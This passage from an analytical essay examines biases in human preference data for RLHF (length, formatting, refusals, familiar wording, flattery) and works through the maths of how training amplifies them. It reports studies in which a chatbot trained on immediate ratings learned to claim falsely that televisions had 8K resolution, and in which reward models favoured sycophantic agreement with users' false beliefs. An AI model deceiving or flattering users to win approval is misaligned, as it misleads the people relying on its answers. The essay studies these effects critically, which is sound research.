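| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
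| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Some of these labels cover more than one behaviour. The HH-RLHF feature for uncertainty includes both honest admissions of ignorance and evasive replies that express confusion. Raters have good reason to dislike the evasive ones, so the −14 isn't purely a penalty for honesty. But Movva and colleagues point out that a model trained on the data may learn to avoid both.

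In the Community Alignment dataset, raters' strongest average preference is for lists over prose. They also differ most on this preference, and an estimated 18% of them prefer prose.

The +19 for Markdown on Arena looks much larger than LMSYS's weights. With length held constant, an answer one unit ahead on lists, headers and bold text together would win only about 52% of the time by LMSYS's estimate, against the 60% implied by Movva and colleagues. The two groups used different votes and units, but I would also expect a gap because only LMSYS's regression included a score for each model. If the better models also used more Markdown, the larger estimate includes some of the effect of their quality. The smaller estimate could be too low, because when a model formats nearly all its answers heavily, the regression can count the benefit of formatting as part of that model's strength.

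These short lists explain far more of the raters' behaviour in some datasets than in others. Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained on the full text of the answers. For Arena votes on open-ended questions, a handful of simple features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF the figure was only 30%, so the list misses most of what predicts choices there. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, also found that individual features such as length had weak effects in HH-RLHF, and that combinations mattered more.

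### Datasets that disagree

Raters in HH-RLHF tended to reject answers that helped with violent or illegal requests, while Arena's voters tended to reject refusals. To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose a dozen general features and had a language model check 10,000 pairs per dataset for each one. Preferences on Reddit and Arena were often the opposite of those in the other three datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters favoured an informal tone, which was the most heavily penalised feature in PRISM. Answers that took a critical stance did well with Reddit's readers but not with Community Alignment's raters.

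Some of this probably reflects the setting more than the people. A joke suits a Reddit thread better than a conversation about abortion, the kind of topic PRISM encouraged. But developers commonly mix several datasets in training, and standard methods don't record which setting a choice came from. Opposite preferences may then cancel out, or the model may mostly learn those in the larger dataset.

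The largest effect that Movva and colleagues found on Arena was voters' dislike of refusals. They read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that one model had typically refused a toxic request while the other had complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. So they swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained a small reward model on the result, and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Without the swaps, the reward model scored 8.9% on safety, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to favour unsafe answers. With 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%. Its scores on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

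The gain, which the paper's abstract gives as "+37%", is 37 percentage points, and the score more than quintupled. Movva and colleagues measured this in a reward model and didn't use it to train a chatbot. The result is still stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed only the labels and the reward model's behaviour changed with them.

The same swaps changed Arena's ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. The Interconnects writer's suspicion about refusals therefore looks right. Style control wouldn't have detected the effect of refusals, because refusal isn't one of the four features LMSYS controls for.

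### Correlation and cause

None of these regressions can prove that raters chose an answer because of a particular feature, and Movva and colleagues warn that their features only correlate with raters' choices. In Community Alignment, for example, raters penalised answers that brought up sustainability, but they seem to have disliked its irrelevance to the request. A user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got a lecture on renting and thrift shopping, and a beginner who wanted to build a website got advice about renewable-powered hosting. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

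Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, explain why the problem is so general. Two options usually differ in many ways, and a single choice doesn't reveal which differences mattered. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, and common sense rules out a preference for universities that come early in the alphabet. A standard preference model lacks that common sense and can attribute the choice to any difference its features represent.

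One remedy is to show people what a model would infer from each of their choices and let them correct it. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, and found that the corrections improved predictions of later choices. They haven't tested it on chatbot answers, which may be harder to describe. Fifteen named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between chatbot answers, compared with 14–17% in the other domains they tried.

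Some of Community Alignment's raters had written down the reasons for their choices, and Movva and colleagues checked the features against them. In 60% of 5,000 cases, the stated reason matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. This makes it more likely that the features reflect what raters noticed, but it doesn't prove it, because people are often wrong about why they chose something.

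The distinction between correlation and cause matters less for training than for repair, because a reward model learns from raters' choices and not from their reasons. If it learns to penalise sustainability, it may do so even when a user asks how to cut a factory's emissions. For repair, telling raters to be fairer to environmental advice would not help if they dislike it only when it ignores the question.

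### Familiar text

Raters may also favour text simply because it is familiar. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before and things that are easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the equivalent in preference data typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model, one trained only to continue text, gives it. Their model of the reward is

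$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\epsilon$ is noise, and a positive $\alpha$ means that raters reward typical text for its own sake.

To estimate $\alpha$, they took pairs of answers from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset that had the same correctness rating, and checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. Raters did, whichever of two base models was used to compute the probabilities. The pairs were matched on correctness but not on clarity or organisation. Clear writing may well be more probable too, so part of the estimated $\alpha$ could be a reasonable preference for it.

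A bias of this kind would make a model's answers less varied. Putting the reward above into the ideal solution for RLHF gives a policy proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1+\alpha/\beta} \, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the reference model produces one four times as often as the other. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 1.5, so the trained model produces the common joke eight times as often as the other. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose this effect as one cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving much the same answer to an open-ended request.

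### Whether raters taught models to "delve"

Typicality bias can't easily explain words that models use far more often than people do. The most famous is "delve", which became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release. One popular theory, which Alex Hern put forward in the *Guardian* in 2024, is that the word came from raters in African countries such as Nigeria, where it is more common in business English.

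In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", whose increased use in scientific abstracts was probably due to language models. They found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training text explained the overuse. A comparison of Llama models before and after they were tuned to follow instructions was consistent with a role for human feedback. But such tuning usually also trains models to imitate example answers, so the words could have come from those examples.

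They also ran an exploratory online study to see whether people prefer text containing these words. Participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words, which is evidence against the simple explanation that raters liked "delve" and models learned it from them. But by then many people knew "delve" as a sign of AI writing and may have marked it down for that reason, whereas raters who worked before ChatGPT's release had no such association.

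In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward imitated the feedback process more closely. They showed participants versions of a text with and without words that Llama overuses, and participants systematically preferred the versions with them. Because the versions differed mainly in those words, this is better evidence of cause than any regression on existing data. The experiment shows that ordinary people's choices could push a model towards such vocabulary, but we would need OpenAI's own comparisons and example answers to establish that they did so in ChatGPT's case. Rater taste is a plausible cause of word overuse in general, with some experimental support, but the evidence for "delve" itself is weak.

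## When a rater preference counts as an error

A shared preference for long answers is a harmful bias only if it leads raters to pick worse answers, so we need a standard for what makes an answer better. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot, "Can I swim after cataract surgery?" One answer says in 90 words not to swim for the first month, explains the risk of infection and names the main warning signs. The other gives the same advice in 300 words, adding tips on showering, a fuller list of warning signs and general remarks about recovery. Both answers are accurate, and most raters pick the longer one.

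A developer could judge that choice by at least four standards:

| Standard | Better answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What raters choose after checking the facts | Probably the long one | Both answers are accurate, so checking gives raters no reason to change their minds |
| What experts choose | Unclear | Doctors tend to write short answers but give longer ones higher marks |
| What the developer's written policy says | The short one, if the policy ties length to the difficulty of the question | This is close to a yes-or-no question |
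| What serves the user later | Depends on the patient | One patient may need the fuller list of warning signs, and another may skim past it |

The raters' choice is probably fine by the first standard and an error by the third. If the long answer had wrongly allowed swimming after a week, the short answer would also be the better choice by the first standard, provided the raters caught the mistake.

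### Fact-checking and expert opinion

Checking the facts is enough to settle easy cases, such as when Wu and Aji's crowd raters ranked long answers full of major errors above short correct ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies a similar standard to reward models, using mathematics questions with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. Under this standard, length alone should not change the reward when correctness stays the same. This works well in mathematics, where a correct solution can be longer without being more useful. But a longer medical answer can contain more useful information, so two accurate answers may differ in value.

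Doctors seem better placed to judge that value. For *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues collected 26,804 choices between AI answers from more than 736 clinicians, who tended to choose the longer answer. For 5,168 of these choices, the same clinician also scored both answers on safety criteria. The chosen answer scored worse on harmlessness in only 4% of these comparisons and worse on accuracy in only 2%, but it scored no better on harmlessness in 46% and no better on accuracy in 39%.

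Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety. That seems a little harsh, because most of the 46% are ties, and a doctor who finds two answers equally safe has to choose on some other ground. They also report that "surface" features predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, but those features include clarity and completeness, which patients have good reason to want. More worryingly, clinicians gave failing marks for harmlessness to about 50% of the longer answers and 23% of the shorter ones. Harder cases may draw longer answers, so this doesn't prove that length causes harm.

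Doctors' own writing suggests a preference for short answers. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) had nine eye surgeons answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by revising an AI draft. Answers from scratch averaged 90 characters, and AI-assisted ones about 340. When the surgeons edited a draft directly, they usually shortened it, and one said he would answer a question about swimming with a simple "no". Yet other surgeons in the group, who rated the answers without knowing how they were produced, found the AI-assisted ones more accurate, more complete and safer.

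The surgeons may have written so little because typing is tedious, not because they thought patients needed no more. Some patients want longer answers. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 3 was ideal. Physicians' answers averaged 2.4 (too short), and the AI's averaged 3.4 (slightly too long).

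### Written policies and later results

A practical advantage of a written policy is that raters can know it in advance. The rubric in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a framework for testing health chatbots, gives its top score only to responses whose length and depth match the complexity of the query. This favours the 90-word answer about swimming, but the rubric also rewards valuable, relevant information, so a grader could defend the longer answer.

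Policies also change with the purpose of the ratings. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters had different priorities when labeling training data than in the final evaluation, so the same choice could follow the policy in one task and violate it in the other.

The user's later benefit is closest to what most people want from advice, but it is the hardest standard to observe. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes it measurable by simulating customers who ask a chatbot which of three products to buy. Only the chatbot can see each product's features. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacks a required feature gets −1. Otherwise, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when the cheapest one that suited them cost $400 gets 0.8.

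Liang and colleagues trained a small chatbot model on ratings from simulated customers, played by another language model. When the customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily over training while utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim falsely, for example, that televisions had 8K resolution. When the customers saw the outcome of their purchase before rating it, training raised both satisfaction and utility. The chatbot trained on these later ratings also did better in a study with human participants.

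Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on long and short medical answers. It would have to check whether patients stayed out of the pool and recognised an infection, not just whether they liked the answer. There is some reason to expect those results to differ. In a study of 11 people in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants were more likely to scan long answers than to read them through, but when asked about length they tended to say they valued the longer ones. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports that 16 primary care physicians rated AI drafts above human ones for empathy and communication style. The AI drafts were also longer and harder to read, which the physicians would hardly notice but some patients would.

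### When length deserves credit

The main argument for leaving some length preference in a reward model is that some requests call for longer answers. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) calls these requests length-sensitive and gives the example of an open-ended question that begins "Explain to me like I'm five". A specific question, such as what makes garlic spicy, is length-neutral, and users want a direct answer. A correction that removes the effect of length everywhere will therefore serve length-sensitive requests badly.

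Their alternative, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), computes the reward as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

where $q$ scores the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\ell$ scores its length. Training pushes $q$ to be uncorrelated with length and $\ell$ to be strongly correlated with it. The weight $w$ depends only on the prompt, so the model can learn to reward length for one request and ignore it for another.

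Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model and two blanket corrections. One correction balances the training data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. The other, ODIN, learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score. The main test used WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions.

| Reward model | Agreement with raters | Errors where raters chose the longer answer | Errors where raters chose the shorter answer |
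|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both blanket corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. This is weaker support for the argument than it looks, because the theory is about prompts, but the experiment classified a pair as length-sensitive if raters had picked the longer answer. If a rater picked a padded answer to the garlic question, that pair would count as length-sensitive.

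Agreement with raters also can't show whether the raters were right. If they often chose long answers for bad reasons, a good correction should reduce agreement with them. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, saw a similar loss of agreement after applying their own correction, and took it as a sign that the reward model had stopped using length as a shortcut.

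The trained policies give somewhat better evidence. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM-trained policy's answers 37% of the time and the ordinary policy's 28% of the time, and the rest were ties. The ALBM answers were also shorter, averaging 228 tokens against 261, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result. ALBM agreed with raters more often than the ordinary reward model did with one base model, but slightly less often with two others.

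Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, ask what people and AI judges are responding to when they favour long answers. They split the quality that a judge $e$ sees in an answer $z$ to a request $x$ into two parts:

$$Q_e(z|x) \propto D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer for reasons that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, estimated by conditional entropy. Longer answers usually contain more information, but repeating a sentence adds none.

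To separate the two, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers in different ways and judge them against its ordinary answers. Answers repeated three times, which were longer but had no added information, lost more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost heavily. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Answers averaging 708 words won 71% of the time against ordinary answers of about 364 words, but those averaging 913 words won only 67%.

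AI judges also tend to favor longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank about 1.3 places better on one test. But Hu and colleagues also had 25 people from the tech industry compare the answers. Concise answers beat ordinary ones only 11% of the time, while detailed answers beat them 62% of the time. When the researchers matched the rival answers for length, those figures moved to 30% and 56%, so differences in length explained part of the gap.

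By contrast, a statistical adjustment for length, similar to Arena's style control, gave the concise answers a 35% win rate, compared with 11% among human raters. Hu and colleagues treat this gap as a defect in the adjustment. It is a defect if the aim is to predict people's choices, but not necessarily if the aim is to correct those choices.

The whole analysis has the same limit, because information mass helps explain why people choose long answers but doesn't measure whether they need the information. In the swimming example, general remarks about recovery would add information mass, just as another warning sign would.

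Results from real patient messages suggest that extra length helps most when an answer is very short. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, and the longer ones scored higher for satisfaction. AI replies averaged 1,471 characters, and their length had no clear effect. The pattern in clinicians' replies did not appear in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), where word count didn't predict overall quality ratings for diabetes advice from either clinicians or a chatbot.

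### Approval that misleads

Flattery is a stronger case for overruling people's immediate reactions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how readily 11 language models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

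The rates for advice requests and harmful actions cover only the minority of replies that clearly took a side. Every Reddit post had the same verdict, so a model that answered at random would also side with about half the posters. The models are also old now. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the tests took place between March and August 2025 on models including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

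Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then tested how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the difference the flattering version made, in points on a seven-point scale.

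| Participants' response | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the flattering versions more, and often described them as objective or honest. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the reply less, but the flattery swayed them just as much. A developer who trained a model on these quality ratings would reward replies that made people less willing to apologise.

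The experiments had no neutral reply, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. This matters most for the real conflicts, where some participants may have behaved well and had good reason to dislike a chatbot that insisted otherwise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because they at least came with an outside verdict that the person was in the wrong. None of the experiments tracked whether participants made up with the other person.

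### Who gets to decide

Adults can decide for themselves whether they want a thorough answer or a kind word, so a developer that marks down the answers users vote for may just be imposing its own taste. It may also have a financial motive, since shorter answers cost less to generate. Even the outside verdicts in Cheng and colleagues' study came from Reddit readers, whose norms others may not share.

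People prefer different kinds of medical advice. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) had people in urban India choose between two medical chatbots, and those with more education tended to prefer a different one from those with less. Participants often took concise, directive language as a sign of competence and found a chatbot that offered options less credible. A developer who assumed that good advice always lays out the options would be overriding their preference.

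Counting votes isn't neutral either. A model trained to satisfy the majority of Community Alignment's raters would impose lists on the minority who prefer prose. The developer also decides who votes, what they see and when they are asked. For example, the rating a customer gives before discovering that the television isn't 8K is no more authentic than the one they give afterwards.

A developer can correct some votes using the users' later judgement rather than its own taste. This is easiest to defend when an answer won by misleading people. Some preferences, such as a liking for lists, remain after a check of the facts, and for those it makes more sense to let each user choose.

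A preference for long answers is harder to classify. Customers soon find out that a television lacks a feature they were promised, but a patient who skimmed a 300-word answer and missed a warning sign may never learn that a shorter one would have helped, and may keep voting for long answers.

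## How training enlarges a small bias

Raters who pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time are almost indifferent to length, but a model trained on their choices can end up writing answers longer than nearly all of its earlier ones. This happens because training makes higher-scoring answers more likely rather than reproducing the 55–45 split. If length adds a little to every score, answers keep growing until the penalty for diverging from the reference model outweighs the gain.

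### From a 55% lean to much longer answers

Suppose a reward model scores quality correctly but adds a bonus for length:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\ell$ is its length, measured in standard deviations from the average length of the reference model's answers to that prompt. If two answers are equally good and raters pick the one that is one standard deviation longer 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives $b = \log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$.

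The ideal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is now $e^{q/\beta}$ times $e^{b\ell/\beta}$. Assume that the reference model's lengths follow a normal distribution and that quality doesn't depend on length. The quality factor then boosts long and short answers equally, so it drops out of the distribution of lengths:

$$p(\ell) \propto e^{-\ell^2/2}\, e^{b\ell/\beta} \propto e^{-(\ell - b/\beta)^2/2}$$

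This is the same bell curve as before, moved up by $b/\beta$ standard deviations. With $\beta = 0.1$ it moves up by 2, so the average answer after training is longer than about 98% of the reference model's answers. If the reference model's answers averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the new average is 300. An answer from the trained model is longer than one from the reference model about 92% of the time, but raters would choose it over an equally good reference answer only about 60% of the time.

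The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it is very small at first. Moving the average length by $s$ standard deviations adds $bs$ to the reward and $\beta s^2/2$ to the penalty. The first standard deviation adds 0.20 to the reward and 0.05 to the penalty. The second adds 0.20 to the reward and 0.15 to the penalty. After that, each further step adds more to the penalty than to the reward.

The outcome depends on $\beta$ as much as on the raters. The table shows how far the average length moves, in standard deviations.

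| How often raters pick an answer one standard deviation longer | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 55% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 4.1 | 8.1 |

*Verbalized Sampling* traces the loss of variety in model outputs to raters' preference for familiar text. Training enlarges this small preference in the same way, by dividing it by a small $\beta$.

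The larger numbers in the table aren't realistic. An answer eight standard deviations longer than average may run into a length limit, and raters who prefer 300 words to 200 may not prefer 600 to 300. Real training also stops well short of the ideal policy. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 in units of reward, the same formula predicts a gain of 10 standard deviations in quality at $\beta = 0.1$, which nobody achieves.

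The assumption that quality and length are unrelated matters too. If they are jointly normal with covariance $c$, the length shifts by $(b + c)/\beta$. In the main example, the shift grows from 2 to 3 when $c = 0.1$ and disappears when $c = -0.2$. So if a model's answers get longer in training, its raters weren't necessarily biased, because the longer answers may have been better.

### Why best-of-n does less

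Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model has a much smaller effect. Suppose again that quality has a standard deviation of 1, so the whole reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.02$. The highest of 16 rewards lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Length contributes only part of that lead, and the expected length of the selected answer rises by

$$\frac{0.2}{1.02} \times 1.77 \approx 0.35$$

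standard deviations. In the example with 200-word answers, that is about 17 extra words instead of 100. Even best-of-256 gives only about 28.

Only one of the 16 answers is selected, usually for its quality, and this limits the shift toward longer answers. If all 16 were equally good, the shift would be 1.77. A length bias therefore does the most damage on prompts where the answers barely differ in quality.

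Best-of-16 is also much weaker optimisation. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 1.84 by the formula from Beirami and colleagues, while the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would have a divergence of 52 with this reward. Most training runs fall between the two. The share of their divergence that comes from changes in length depends on how hard it is for the policy to improve quality instead.

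### The general rule, and flattery

The same calculation works for any behaviour that can be measured in an answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call this measure $g$ and prove that, for the ideal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

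Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the reference model's answers, the behaviour tends to come with a higher $e^{r/\beta}$. For gentle training (large $\beta$), the right-hand side is roughly $\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)/\beta$. For length in the main example, this is again $b/\beta$.

For a yes-or-no behaviour such as agreeing with a user's false belief, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over answers that correct the user. Suppose agreement adds 0.2 to the reward and nothing else differs. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A reference model that agreed 20% of the time ends up agreeing 65% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time ends up at 7%. A biased reward therefore adds fairly little agreement when the reference model reliably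 gives the right answer.

Harder training can also reverse a bias, because the averages $m_1$ and $m_0$ depend heavily on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, and corrections score 0 except for one in a hundred, which is excellent and scores 5. At $\beta = 2$, training raises the odds of agreement by about half. At $\beta = 0.5$, it cuts them by a factor of about 30, because the policy has learned to write the excellent corrections. Shapira and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that the average reward determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less common only when training is gentle.

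If the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters pick the agreeing one. The kind of answer that wins more often can therefore have the lower average reward. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons but have a slightly lower average reward.

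Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models trained on human comparisons favour agreement with the user. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and wrongly suggests that it can. In others, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. The accurate answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the supportive answers did on roughly 30–40%.

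The researchers then sorted the prompts by this gap and applied best-of-n sampling to a different language model. As $n$ grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction. This supports the theory's main prediction about the direction of the change.

The 30–40% figure is harder to interpret. An instruction to support the user also changes an answer's tone, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts don't contain a false belief. One is a question about the model's favourite colour, and in one template the user suggests the correct answer.

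Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that reward models learn more flattery when the person who writes a request also judges the answers, as in HH-RLHF. Their reasoning is that a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to favour the answer that repeats it.

### Length in real training runs

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT's human comparisons, upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and RLCD, a set of synthetic preferences. The models are now very old, but few later studies examine the process as thoroughly.

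| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average length after PPO with triple the KL weight | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The longer answer won 55.7% of WebGPT's human comparisons, and after training the model's answers were more than twice as long. To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the reward gain remained, but this estimate is shaky because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands. A run with triple the KL weight had more overlap, and the share was still only 15%.

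These runs also give a rough test of the formula $b/\beta$, which predicts that tripling the KL weight cuts the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT the growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, somewhat more than predicted. On the other two datasets it hardly changed. This may be because the answers were already close to a length limit in the case of Stack Exchange, but the RLCD result doesn't fit the formula. The formula explains well why length grows, but it predicts the amount of growth poorly.

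In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues trained the policy without the reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. AI judges then compared its outputs with those of the model from before PPO.

| Method | WebGPT: wins | WebGPT: tokens | Stack Exchange: wins | RLCD: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 230 | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with a reward for length only | 56% | 118 | 59% | 64% |
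| Longest of 8 answers, no training | 48% | 141 | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length reproduced nearly all of the gain in win rate. Training on it must have changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of the time with answers of 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out padding and repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more description. They also warn that the judges may just have liked long answers, but the experiment is better evidence that the learned rewards added little beyond length.

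### Why reward models overrate length

The reward model in the worked example learned the raters' bias exactly, but real reward models can learn a stronger one. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would match the raters 55.7% of the time, and the trained reward model matched them only 61.5% of the time. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

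Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by following the reward model's scores for individual pairs of answers during training. In most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close, so the model had learned little about which was better. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, including in most of its confident mistakes. A small model can easily detect length but may not be able to tell whether an explanation is sound. If longer answers are often sounder, the weight the reward model puts on length also reflects raters' preference for soundness.

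Balancing the WebGPT data by length removed the correlation with length, but the reward model then matched raters only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, a correlation of 0.62 remained after balancing.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used counterfactual pairs to separate five features of an answer from its content: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add it, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the effects of rewriting for those of the feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four features, and the researchers judged those for vagueness, which required expert knowledge.

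The paper reports two measures. With $\Delta s_i$ as the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it, and $h_i = 1$ if the human majority chose the version with the feature and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\big|$$

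Skew is how often the reward model favours the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. The results are averages over four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

These reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's. The difference in sign matters more, because people slightly disliked these features when they were added for no reason, while the reward models gave higher scores to responses that had them.

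People's dislike of the longer versions is consistent with the earlier evidence that raters favour length. In ordinary data, longer answers often contain more, whereas GPT-4o was told to lengthen these answers and change nothing else. A reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of content will also reward length that adds no content.

The reward models did not exaggerate every bias. They favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and their skew for sycophancy was slightly smaller than people's.

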